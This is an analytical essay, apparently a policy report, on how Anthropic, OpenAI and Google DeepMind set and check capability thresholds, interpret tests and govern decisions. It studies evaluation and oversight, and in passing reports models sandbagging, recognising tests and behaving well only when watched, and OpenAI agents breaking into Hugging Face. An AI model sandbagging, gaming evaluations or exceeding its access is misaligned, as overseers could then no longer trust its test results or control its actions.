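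Even how long a fifth of a generation is depends on which dates are used. OpenAI previewed o1 in September 2024, announced o3 that December and released it in April 2025. The generation took about 14 weeks from preview to announcement, or 31 weeks from preview to release, so a fifth of it is about three or six weeks. OpenAI gives four weeks as its example.

### What an outsider could check

The table assesses the main thresholds using the questions a planner would ask about a signpost. "Source" means the data that would show whether a threshold has been met.

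| Threshold | Measure | Level | Source | Reading date | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, known weapons | Help to people with basic training | "Significantly" | No deciding test named | Risk report every 3 to 6 months | No |
| Anthropic, novel weapons | Replacing a scarce specialist | The whole task | No deciding test named | Same | No |
| Anthropic, sabotage | Reliance, access and ability to deceive | "Plausible" | Tests and internal practice | Same | No |
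| Anthropic, automated research | Staff replaced, or pace of progress | All researchers, or double the pace | No index of progress named | Same | Pace partly, cause no |
| OpenAI, biology, High | Help to novices since 2021 | "Meaningful" | Tests with unpublished cut-offs | Before a covered release | No |
| OpenAI, cyber, Critical | Working attacks without human help | "Many" systems | Tests with unpublished cut-offs | Before a covered release, sometimes during development | Partly |
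| OpenAI, self-improvement, Critical | A superhuman research agent, or time per generation | A fifth of the 2024 time | Tests, and the company's own pace | Same | Pace partly |
| Google DeepMind, weapons and cyber | Added expected harm | "Severe scale" | Tests with unpublished alert levels | Before a new frontier model's first outside release | No |
| Google DeepMind, acceleration | Pace of AI progress | "Substantially" faster | Tests and internal records | Same | Pace partly |
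| Google DeepMind, automation | Replacing any Google team that improves AI | All its work, at similar cost | Tests and internal records | Same | No |

No row gives an outsider everything needed to repeat the reading. The dates come closest, but many depend on a model's release, and the lab decides when to release a model or whether to keep it for internal use. Anthropic's schedule also covers some unreleased models. The company must publish an analysis within 30 days of deciding that an internal model poses significantly greater sabotage or research risks than those it has already analysed in public. An outsider cannot see when the 30 days begin.

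Cyberattacks are the most promising case for outside checks, because an exploit either works or it doesn't. An independent team with access to a model could count the flaws the model finds in widely used software. But a released model has filters that block such work, while OpenAI runs its own tests on versions that almost never refuse. If outsiders fail to get an exploit from the public version, their failure is weak evidence of what the model can do without filters.

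Outsiders can estimate the pace of progress by testing each new public model, but they cannot see unreleased models and would struggle to separate the effect of automation from that of new staff and chips. Google DeepMind says it may use information about its own progress to assess its research thresholds, since it doesn't expect anyone else to put significantly more effort into such research. This is sensible, but it leaves much of the evidence inside the company.

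Outsiders could also look for indirect signs. A lab that could replace all its researchers at a competitive cost might stop advertising for them, and anyone can read job adverts. But the adverts are fairly weak evidence, because such a lab might keep hiring out of habit or caution, and a lab might also stop hiring because it had run short of money.

### Other ways to write a threshold

METR's comparison of frameworks also covers Meta and xAI, which took different approaches in 2025. Meta's Frontier AI Framework started from catastrophic outcomes, and its test was whether a model would uniquely enable someone to cause one. The word "uniquely" makes the result depend on what other tools exist, so a model may not meet the test if a rival has already released one that gives the same help.

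xAI, the company behind the Grok models, published actual numbers in its Risk Management Framework of August 2025. One required a model to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries, such as requests for help with weapons. An outsider with a similar set of questions could run that check. It measures a safeguard, though, and says little about capability. A model that refuses 96 percent of questions about weapons may know the answers to all of them.

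In China, Shanghai AI Laboratory and the consultancy Concordia AI published a Frontier AI Risk Management Framework. Its red lines mark unacceptable risks, and its yellow lines give early warning that a model is approaching a red line. This matches the planners' distinction between a threshold and a trigger.

### Thresholds for capability and for risk

At the AI Seoul Summit in 2024, companies promised to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable, but most of the thresholds they have written since are for capabilities. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) explains the difference. Unlike a capability threshold, a risk threshold states what likelihood of a given level of harm is too high. For example, a company might decide that its model must not raise the chance of a cyberattack causing a given amount of damage by more than a given number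 of percentage points.

A lab could derive a capability threshold from a risk threshold, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a lab will accept a 1 in 10,000 chance per year that its model helps somebody carry out a mass-casualty attack. It expects 20 serious attempts a year, and its filters stop 90 percent of them, so two get through. To stay within the limit, each of those two must have no more than about a 1 in 20,000 chance of success. The lab could use that figure as its capability threshold. If there are really 200 attempts a year, 20 get through, and the figure becomes 1 in 200,000.

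Nobody knows the number of attempts, and no trial could measure success rates that small. Koessler and colleagues regard risk thresholds as more principled than capability thresholds but harder to evaluate reliably, so they recommend using risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, then basing decisions mainly on the capability thresholds.

The labs have done only part of the first step. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. The figures in the legal document are far lower, at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage from a single incident. Both sets of figures give the size of a harm but no acceptable probability. Google DeepMind's weapons and cyber levels refer to expected harm, which is probability multiplied by size, but give no number for either. Any increase in the chance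 of a severe attack, however tiny, adds to expected harm, so a literal reading would count it. The lab presumably means a larger increase, but outsiders have to guess how large.

### The case for loose wording

Anthropic acknowledges that it "cannot presently give highly specific advance detail" on which evaluations will determine whether a model has passed a threshold. It also acknowledges that different parties may have very different ideas of a good risk assessment.

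Anthropic's first policy was more exact, relying on tests specified in advance and a sixfold buffer between a tested model and the danger level. In October 2024 the company replaced the tests with a requirement to make a positive case that a model was far enough from each threshold. Anthropic argued that preset tests might miss new risks or give warnings too early, and that its best tests changed too often for the board to approve each one beforehand. It also judged the science too immature to predict the right buffer.

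Some evidence supports this view. Anthropic's first policy treated a model's ability to copy itself and survive without human help as grounds for stronger safeguards. A year later, Anthropic concluded that this ability, at the level it had chosen, did not justify them. A lab that had strictly followed the original rule would have spent money and time on protections it didn't need.

Publishing a test can also spoil it. The questions may end up in the next model's training data and raise its score without improving the ability being tested. A capable model might also recognise the test and deliberately do badly, which is called sandbagging and is one of OpenAI's research categories. Some details are dangerous to publish because a good test of weapons knowledge shows which steps are hard. OpenAI notes that nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting.

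These are good reasons to keep test questions secret and revise tests often, but weaker reasons for publishing no cut-off score. OpenAI and Google DeepMind already choose cut-off scores despite the immature science. A lab could publish its score while keeping the questions private. If even the score were sensitive, the lab could file the rule with an outside body before testing, or publish a cryptographic fingerprint of it, a short code that would later prove that nobody had changed the text.

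A threshold needs a wider margin when the measurement is unreliable, as with the flood wall. Planners can also revise a number in public, as they did with the limit on closures of the Thames Barrier. Google DeepMind can change its alert thresholds too. If a model reaches one but the lab judges that the model is still far from the critical level and that the risks remain acceptable, the lab's response may include updating the alert. Without the numbers, outsiders can't tell whether such a change is reasonable or merely convenient for the lab.

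Exact rules also let people notice when a lab breaks them. In its 2024 self-review, Anthropic reported that it had finished one round of evaluations three days after a three-month deadline. The delay was trivial, and the company lengthened the interval to six months to avoid rushed work. But it could report the delay only because its policy set an exact deadline rather than relying on a vague term such as "significantly".

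In February 2026 Anthropic said that ruling out that a model had reached its threshold for automated research was becoming harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". Google DeepMind also warns that its assessments will often involve some subjective analysis.

Independent readers have complained about the same gap. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 edition, argues that the document contains almost nothing about the evaluations, so readers must look for them in the system cards, the reports that accompany each new model. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review of that lab's latest edition, treats the new tracked levels as an improvement but concludes that the framework still depends on internal judgement with limited outside accountability.

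### Persuasion leaves the list

Which risks a lab tracks matters as much as where it sets its thresholds. OpenAI's first framework, from 2023, tracked persuasion alongside dangers such as cyberattacks, but the second dropped it. To be tracked now, a risk must be plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with existing tools, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI decided that persuasion did not meet these criteria, citing its definition of severe harm. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* lists the measures that would replace this tracking, including rules for how models behave, limits on political campaigning with OpenAI's tools, and investigations of misuse.

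*OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a review on the forum LessWrong, called the decision unacceptable. The reviewer had considered the inclusion of persuasion one of the first version's strengths and thought it should at least have become a research category. The reviewer accepts that society must deal with many aspects of persuasion, but does not think this relieves OpenAI of responsibility.

The decision was a particular loss for outsiders because, of all the abilities that OpenAI tracked, persuasion was probably the easiest for a university to check. Researchers can test it without pathogens or classified information, by asking ordinary volunteers their opinions before and after a conversation with a public model.

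Persuasion has since returned in a weaker form. OpenAI's legal document of 2026 lists "harmful manipulation" as one of four risk categories. OpenAI sets capability tiers for the other three but not for manipulation, where it argues that monitoring after release may work better than testing before it. Google DeepMind has a threshold for models that can systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings, but calls it exploratory.

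### How the frameworks score

Several groups have tried to grade the documents as a whole. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* proposed seven criteria, including credibility, robustness, transparency and openness to outside scrutiny, with grades from A to F. It did not rank the companies.

*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), by Stelling and colleagues at the French nonprofit SaferAI, scored twelve frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in safety-critical industries. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and treats risks, and how it governs that process. Scores ranged from 8 to 35 percent. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 52 percent, so much of the shortfall came from practices that no company had yet adopted. Almost none of the frameworks set a quantitative limit on acceptable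 risk.

The percentages depend on how the graders weighted their criteria, and a lab could score well with a document that it then ignored. The lack of numbers is a better-supported finding, because the Future of Life Institute reported a similar gap in 2026. Studies of this kind also go out of date quickly. METR's comparison used version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy and version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's, which the companies have since replaced. Anthropic's replacement moved away from fixed lists of safeguards, so it would probably lose points under a rubric based on precision.

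### Perplexity as a shared measure

On 30 November 2026, OpenAI proposed something closer to a public measure. *People must remain in control of the future*, by OpenAI co-founders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, argues for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they want labs to agree on the limits and to have safeguards in place before each step up. The proposal refers to perplexity as a standard for measuring progress.

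Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. The tester shows the model a passage one piece at a time and records the probability it gave to each piece that actually came next. With N pieces and probabilities p₁ to p_N, the formula is:

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N)

If a model gives three successive words probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, the product is 1/64 and the perplexity is 4. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely words. Lower perplexity is better, and a perfect predictor would score 1.

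This has much of what the existing thresholds lack. It is a number, it takes little computing, and the test text can be harmless. If labs agreed on a fresh set of texts, a testing date, and how to divide the text into pieces, two teams with the same model should get the same answer. The division matters because perplexity per word and perplexity per letter are different numbers. An outside team would also need the model's probabilities, which many public products do not provide.

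A harder problem is that perplexity does not directly measure danger. Further training or better tools can make a model much more useful to an attacker without improving its prediction of ordinary text. A model might therefore stay within a perplexity limit while the abilities described in the labs' frameworks kept growing.

The proposal also named no level. Downes (2026), in the short commentary *People must remain in control of the future*, called it a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That is a little harsh on a first proposal, since labs could agree on a level later. But to choose one, they would need evidence linking a given perplexity to a given danger, and none of the three labs' frameworks includes such a link.

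## How a written threshold becomes a test result

The labs' frameworks don't tie particular scores to particular dangers, so a lab has to argue for the connection each time it assesses a model. Anthropic's threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons, CB-2, is a useful example because the company described its tests for several models in 2026.

### From a weapon to a finding

The process starts with a threat model, an account of who might cause harm and what currently stops them. For CB-2, the attacker is a well-funded team, and the obstacle is that very few people have the expertise the team needs. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) describes the specialist work a model would have to take over, from designing the agent to dispersing it, including checking that it works.

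Nobody can run that experiment, so Anthropic uses safer proxy tasks that require some of the same skills. For Opus 5, these included designing RNA sequences and predicting whether altered shells of a virus used in gene therapy would still package their genetic material. A model is unlikely to replace a leading specialist if it does badly on such tasks, but it may still be far from doing so even if it does well.

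Testers then try to draw out as much of the model's ability as they can, which is called elicitation. Anthropic tests several snapshots of a model during training. It also makes a "helpful-only" version without safeguards, because a refusal can hide an ability.

Interpreting automated scores takes a lot of judgment, so Anthropic also runs exercises with human teams. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes the results for Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November. The two scenarios concerned bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and rare earths. Of the 32 participants, 27 said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without it would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for teams using the earlier Opus 5.5. But no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model often overestimated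 how new its ideas were. Some teams had trouble with the software around the model, so the exercise may have understated the model's abilities.

The time saved had nearly doubled, but the plans remained poor. Anthropic concluded that the model had not crossed CB-2. Mowshowitz agreed, but complained that Anthropic had not explained "what kind of higher number would have triggered the threshold".

For Opus 5, Anthropic reached the same finding by comparison. The model did about as well as the earlier Mythos 5 on the automated tests, and slightly better on some, but Anthropic had other evidence that Mythos 5 was stronger in this field. Anthropic had already placed Mythos 5 below the threshold, so it placed Opus 5 there too. This saves a lot of work, and Anthropic may skip expensive human trials for models that do not advance the frontier. But a mistake about one model carries over to the next,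 and Anthropic had called its judgment on Mythos 5 much less clear than its judgments on previous models.

"Not reached" is one of three possible findings. Another is that a model has reached the threshold, as OpenAI found for cyberattacks in September. InfoQ's *GPT-6 Astra Is the First Model OpenAI Classifies as Critical for Cybersecurity* (2026) reports that the model found unknown flaws in a browser and an operating system and built working exploits. These results are close to the ability the threshold describes, so the testers hardly needed a proxy.

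The remaining finding is that a lab "cannot rule out" that a model has crossed a threshold. The Opus 5 card says it is difficult to be fully confident about whether a model crosses CB-1, Anthropic's threshold for known weapons. Anthropic therefore "conservatively" treats the model as having the ability and applies the matching safeguards.

### Why labs stopped proving that models were safe

A proxy is easier than the real task, so failing it is strong evidence that a model is below the threshold, but passing it is only weak evidence that the model is above. A set of proxies can therefore clear weak models. If a model passes them all, testers call the set saturated, and the lab has little evidence about which side of the threshold the model is on.

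In *Challenges in Creating "If-Then Commitments" for Extreme Security*, Painter (2025), METR's policy director, argued that to show a model is incapable, a lab has to give it harder and harder tasks until it starts to fail. It is easy to slip from this into merely exploring what the model can do. METR had spent months designing research tasks that took experts eight hours, and models were already doing roughly as well as the experts had in their first two hours.

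By January 2026, METR's updated task set had relatively few tasks that the newest models could not complete, according to *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026). The commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that Anthropic's best task-based tests of automated research have also saturated.

Harder tests are expensive because someone has to measure how long the tasks take people. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI*, an essay on LessWrong, gives the example of 50 new tasks of 32 hours each. Having two specialists attempt every task would take 3,200 hours and easily cost more than a million dollars, not including task design.

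By then, Anthropic had already changed its standard of proof in practice. For Claude Opus 4, it ran trials to measure how much the model helped people plan to acquire a bioweapon, had experts probe the model, and gave it virology problems. Anthropic's *System card* (2025) reported that the company could not rule out that the model gave dangerous help, and the company released the model under stricter safeguards.

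If a lab must show that a model is safe, an unclear test result means it has to add safeguards, which it wouldn't have to do if the rule required it to show that the model is dangerous first. Requiring the lab to show safety also means it can justify a precaution without having to demonstrate a catastrophe.

A drawback of "cannot rule out" is that it covers both a model just short of the threshold and one far beyond it. The Opus 5 card says that once the right safeguards are in place, it matters less whether a model has crossed the threshold, so Anthropic may discuss the question in less detail. That is reasonable while the safeguards are adequate for either model, but a lab that stops measuring may not notice when a model becomes too capable for them. *Section 2*, a set of notes on the card for Claude Mythos Preview, describes a similar change in Anthropic's February 2026 policy, which puts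 less emphasis on ruling abilities in or out and more on overall risk.

### A trial with 153 novices

Instead of relying on a proxy, evaluators can watch people attempt the work with harmless materials. By 2025, models were outscoring experts on benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) about biological knowledge and laboratory troubleshooting. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such models helped people with minimal laboratory experience.

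The researchers recruited 153 novices, mostly undergraduates, for eight weeks of work in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Their five tasks together resembled the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence, and nobody taught them how to do the work. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters off. The other 76 had only the internet. The staff who judged the samples did not know which group had produced them.

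Four people with AI models (5.2 percent) completed the three core tasks, compared with five people without them (6.6 percent). The researchers had planned the trial around rates of 40 and 19 percent. Specialists and forecasters had expected 27 and 12 percent.

The models did seem to help with parts of the work. In the group that had them, 69 percent grew cells successfully, compared with 55 percent in the other group, and the group with models had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Combining all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that models made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6.

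Several factors may explain the gap between benchmark scores and lab results. Benchmark questions are usually written in expert language, while a novice may not know what to ask or may not notice when an answer is wrong. In the cloning task, models often gave incorrect DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Forty percent of participants with access to models never uploaded a picture of their work. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

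The trial is better evidence about novices than a quiz is, but it doesn't show that the models were safe. So few people finished that the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The volunteers used Claude Opus 4, among other models, so the trial bears directly on Anthropic's 2025 decision. Its result suggests that the help was smaller than the benchmarks implied, but it can't rule out that the help was significant. The results appeared in February 2026, nearly eight months after the first session, and models have improved since the trial.

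### What a negative result is worth

A test can miss a model above the threshold or raise a false alarm about one below it. Its sensitivity is the share of above-threshold models it flags, and its specificity is the share of below-threshold models it clears.

Suppose that 20 percent of models are above a threshold and a test has 80 percent sensitivity and 90 percent specificity. These numbers are assumptions, since nobody has a collection of models known to be above a catastrophic threshold on which to check a test. Among 1,000 models, the results would be:

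| | Above the threshold | Below the threshold | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test is positive | 160 | 80 | 240 |
| Test is negative | 40 | 720 | 760 |
| All | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |

The chance that the model is above the threshold is 67 percent after a positive result (160 out of 240) and 5 percent after a negative one (40 out of 760). If the lab wants that chance below 1 percent before clearing a model, this test can never be enough on its own, and the lab would have to write "cannot rule out" even after a negative result.

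A second negative result from a fully independent test would cut the chance from 5 percent to about 1 percent. But two biology quizzes with the same prompts and testers are likely to miss the same models, so the chance would fall by less.

The assumed share of new models above the threshold rises as models improve. If it reaches half, a model with the same negative result has an 18 percent chance of being above the threshold. A lab can therefore get the same result from the same test on two generations of models, yet have much less reason to be confident that the second is below the threshold.

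The arithmetic also shows that a lab learns almost nothing from a saturated test, because the test almost always gives the same result. If a test is so easy that it flags 99 percent of the models above the threshold and 80 percent of those below it, a positive result raises the chance that a model is above the threshold only from 20 to 24 percent.

Models may also recognise that they are being tested. Anthropic reported in the model card for Claude Opus 4.6 that the model could often tell tests from real use, even when it did not mention this (quoted in Mowshowitz, *Claude Opus 4.6*). Mowshowitz thought this was not yet distorting the results much, but Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists as a limitation that such awareness may be more common than the company believes.

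Sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly, would lower a test's sensitivity. If sensitivity in the example fell from 80 to 40 percent, the chance that a model with a negative result is above the threshold would rise from 5 to 14 percent. High scores would still be mostly reliable evidence of ability, because a model can hide an ability it has much more easily than it can display one it lacks. In tests of behaviour, the distortion usually makes a model look safer, since it may behave well only while it thinks someone is checking.

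### Triggers for something that doubles

For the flood wall, the trigger was the threshold minus the rise expected during construction. When a quantity keeps doubling, the amount it gains during the lead time depends on how large it already is, so the planner has to divide instead:

trigger = threshold ÷ 2^(lead time ÷ doubling time)

The best-known measure of this kind for AI is the time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines it as the task length, measured by how long a human expert would take, at which a model is predicted to succeed with a given reliability, usually 50 percent. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks, and that the horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months.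 In January, METR had put the doubling time at 131 days (about four months) since 2023 and 196 days (about six and a half months) over the longer run.

Suppose a lab needs nine months to prepare its safeguards. At the current pace, the measure would double 2.5 times in that period, growing 5.7-fold, so the lab must set the trigger at about one sixth of the threshold. The table compares the current pace with a doubling time of seven months, using an invented threshold of 160 hours, or about a month of full-time work.

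| | Doubling every 3.6 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in nine months | 5.7-fold | 2.4-fold |
| Trigger, as a share of the threshold | 18% | 41% |
| Trigger for a 160-hour threshold | 28 hours | 66 hours |
| Trigger if the lab tests only every six months | 9 hours | 36 hours |

Under this threshold, the best public models would be about to reach the trigger. A lab that tested every six months should have started work long ago, because the interval between tests counts towards the lead time.

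A lab that needs nine months to prepare safeguards and expects the horizon to double every seven months would start work when the horizon reached 66 hours. If the horizon then doubled every 3.6 months, it would reach the 160-hour threshold in less than five months, and the safeguards would arrive more than four months late. Cutting the lead time from nine months to three would help far more than a better forecast, since at the faster rate the lab could start at 56 percent of the threshold instead of 18 percent. Lead time is also a practical reason to treat a model as having crossed the threshold when the result is in doubt, because it is close to zero if the safeguards already exist and the lab applies them to every new model.

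The doubling time seems fairly robust. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reworked the data to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people, and the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation. The horizons are less certain, since a systematic error in the human times could shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, equivalent to a little over four months of progress at the current pace.

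Equal multiples of task length may also represent unequal steps in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that going from 3 to 30 minutes is much easier for models than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. The unevenness is mostly between 2 and 30 minutes, so it matters less for today's models, but longer tasks need checking too.

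A larger dispute concerns what the measure means outside the test. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared estimates based on METR's chart with figures from inside OpenAI and Google. At 80 percent reliability, the estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's own horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. If a danger depends on messy real work, a trigger on METR's scale might come much too early. That would waste money, but it is a safer mistake than overlooking a danger because of the novices' results if the benchmarks turned out to be right.

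METR's time horizon mostly measures performance on software tasks, and no such scale exists for weapons. It isn't clear what one sixth of a scarce specialist's ability would mean. *Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'* (Pistillo, 2025) suggests that standards bodies list "precursory capabilities", the component abilities that lead up to a dangerous one. Labs could use these as triggers, but they would first have to learn how far ahead of the dangerous capability each one tends to appear.

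### How often labs test

Anthropic originally defined its buffer as a sixfold increase in effective compute. A later example from the company has effective compute growing 9-fold in a baseline year. At that rate, the buffer would last about ten months, or about five if the pace of progress doubled. A fixed multiple therefore gives the least warning when progress is fastest.

The 2024 rule, which called for a test after a fourfold increase in compute or six months, whichever came first, adjusted better to a change of pace. In the baseline year, a fourfold increase takes over seven months, so the six-month limit would trigger the test. At the doubled pace, it takes less than four months, so the compute threshold would trigger it.

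Under the three companies' current frameworks, the timing of most tests depends on model releases or on Anthropic's schedule of risk reports. None of the frameworks gives its safety buffer as a number, so outsiders can't compare the warning the buffer provides with the lead time.

### Measuring the safeguards too

A capability test covers only the "if" part of an if-then commitment. SaferAI, which graded the labs' frameworks, has proposed that labs also quantify the "then", using two measures from risk management in other industries. A key risk indicator tracks how close a model is to causing harm, and a key control indicator tracks how well the safeguards are working. A lab would decide how much risk it will accept, then work out how strong the safeguards must be at each level of the risk indicator.

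Anthropic's experience shows why a separate control measure is useful. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the filters meant to block help with biological weapons did not run on those 133 million chats between May 2025 and April 2026. A daily count of the conversations passing through the filters could have revealed this almost at once, while no test of the model's biology knowledge would have.

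Here is how Anthropic's threshold for known weapons might look in this form. It is an illustration, and all the numbers are invented.

| Part | Illustrative rule |
|---|---|
| Threshold | The model significantly helps people with basic technical training to make a known weapon |
| Key risk indicator | Novices' success rate with the model divided by their rate without it, in a harmless laboratory trial |
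| Trigger | The top of the 95 percent range reaches 2 |
| Key control indicators | Share of conversations that the filters check, and the time skilled testers need to get past them |
| Minimum controls | 99.9 percent of conversations, and 200 hours |
| Readings | Risk every six months, filter coverage daily, testers' attempts monthly |
| Default action | Access closes wherever the controls fall below the minimum |

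The control numbers also have weaknesses. If hired testers fail to get past the filters in two hundred hours, the filters may be strong or the testers may not be very good.

Under this rule, the models of mid-2025 would have reached the trigger. The best estimate in Hong and colleagues' trial was 1.4, but the range extended to 2.6. A larger trial might have narrowed the range enough to keep them below the trigger. The rule would give a lab a reason to pay for a better test, whereas a lab that needs safeguards only after proof of danger can benefit from a small, inconclusive one.

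## Who decides that a threshold has been crossed

At Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, employees decide whether their own company's model has crossed a threshold. During 2026 outside evaluators gained access to much more of the evidence, and new laws require labs to publish and follow their procedures. But evaluators who disagree with a lab's finding can only say so, and sometimes they cannot publish their reasons.

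### From the testers to the chief executive

At Anthropic, internal experts assess the risks and draft the Risk Report, in which the company discusses whether its models have crossed its thresholds. Colleagues criticise the draft before it goes to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy. These two decide whether the assessment is adequate and what happens to the models. The officer also decides how to interpret the policy's wording.

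After the decision is made, it goes with the report and the internal criticism to the board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees hold no shares in Anthropic and choose some of its directors. The company needs their explicit approval only if its case for going ahead rests largely on marginal risk, meaning that its models add relatively little to the danger that other developers' models already pose.

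Anthropic's own staff are a further check. At least 200 employees must receive the report without redactions, and everyone with regular clearance gets a lightly redacted version. Any employee can anonymously report a suspected breach of the policy. A complaint about the Responsible Scaling Officer can go to a member of the board. The board also hears every quarter about all such complaints, including those that investigators rejected. About once a year, an outside firm checks whether Anthropic followed its main procedures, but not whether its judgments were right.

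OpenAI separates the recommendation from the decision. Testers compile their results in a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of company leaders. The group can find that the model has crossed a threshold or that it hasn't, or ask for deeper research. Scores above the company's indicative thresholds aren't decisive, because the group also weighs other evidence, such as how reliable the tests were. When the group needs a final decision, the chair makes it.

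The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, appoints the group's chair and members for one-year terms and can reject their recommendations. Under the framework, company leaders can also decide without the group, so it cannot hold up a release by failing to reach a view. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and demand reports. The board is the only body in the framework that can reverse the chief executive's decisions, but it has to notice a problem and step in.

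Suppose the group finds that a model has reached the High threshold for biology and recommends better filters before release. The framework forbids release until the safeguards are sufficient, but the chief executive makes the final decision on whether they are. If the chief executive disagrees with the group and releases the model, OpenAI has to publish the scope of its tests, their results and its reasoning, but it doesn't have to publish the group's recommendation. Employees can ask for a summary of the recommendation, so they might learn of the disagreement when the public does not.

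Google DeepMind has been less specific about who makes the final decision. The February 2025 edition of its framework assigned response plans to internal councils, including its AGI Safety Council, without explaining which would prevail in a disagreement. A model that had reached a critical level could go on general release only after the appropriate governance body accepted a safety case, a structured argument that the risk is acceptable. The company also aimed to inform governments if such a model posed an unmitigated and material risk to public safety. Under the current edition, version 3.1, the company still judges internally whether a threshold has been crossed.

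### Reviewers of Anthropic's Risk Reports

Anthropic promises an outside review in only two cases. The first is when a Risk Report covers a model that Anthropic has concluded is past its threshold for automated research, and the public version omits so much that a reader couldn't judge that conclusion. The second is when the Long-Term Benefit Trust asks for a review, which it gained the power to do in April 2026.

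The first condition takes effect too late to settle the most important question, which is whether a model has crossed the threshold. An outside review would be most useful when Anthropic finds that a model is just short of the threshold, but that finding means the company doesn't have to get one. The trustees can close this gap if they choose to.

The timing also limits what a reviewer can change. Anthropic sends the report to reviewers after the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer have approved it, and within a week of sending it to the board. The reviewers then have 30 days to comment. Anthropic says it will try to move the whole review ahead of the board's.

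Reviewers see everything except what Anthropic must withhold for legal reasons. They can't reveal confidential information, but they can criticise the redactions in the public version and the company's conduct during the review. Anthropic chooses the reviewers with the trust's approval. Neither the reviewing organisation nor the people doing the review may have a financial interest in Anthropic, and the reviewers and their managers may not be related to, living with or romantically involved with anyone who works there.

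Anthropic has invited more reviews than these rules require. METR (2026) read the unredacted version of a report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might carry out sabotage, and judged that it generally presented the evidence clearly. But METR found that the section on automated research in the February 2026 Risk Report did not adequately support its conclusion. For this review, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, the evaluators saw a draft of Anthropic's internal review and five passages missing from the public version, and Anthropic answered more than two dozen questions. METR expected Anthropic to revise the public text in response. An outside reviewer can therefore get a lab to argue its case better, even without any power over the finding.

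### Evaluators with a desk at the lab

A reviewer who reads a finished report depends on what the lab chose to put in it.

Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, argues for giving outside evaluators closer access in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). Until recently, outsiders usually tested the final version of a model shortly before release. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Testing the final version could not have caught the failure behind the attack, because that failure arose much earlier in development.

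In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised evaluators "employee-like access" and compared them to supervisors who work inside banks. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had begun work. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that the team has six members, with company equipment, workspace and access to internal tools. Anthropic cannot veto their conclusions, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026), but it can require redactions.

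Those redactions can be extensive. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators freely published their main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence they had found most informative. Anthropic said the details could help other developers move faster. METR had the right to disclose the removals, and it listed which important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers know how much is missing, but they must trust METR for much of the argument.

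Access to private text still matters. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares two versions of a passage in Anthropic's August report. Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version, which METR could read, added that a factor above 2 seemed plausible. Anthropic's threshold for automated research involves a doubling, so the omitted words showed how close the judgment was.

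In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research centre that also hosts lab staff. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would have to withdraw from an audit, and also objects that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. The essay appeared a month before Anthropic announced its terms, and the lack of a veto answers part of the criticism. The comparison with banks is still weak, though, because a bank supervisor works for a regulator that can issue binding orders.

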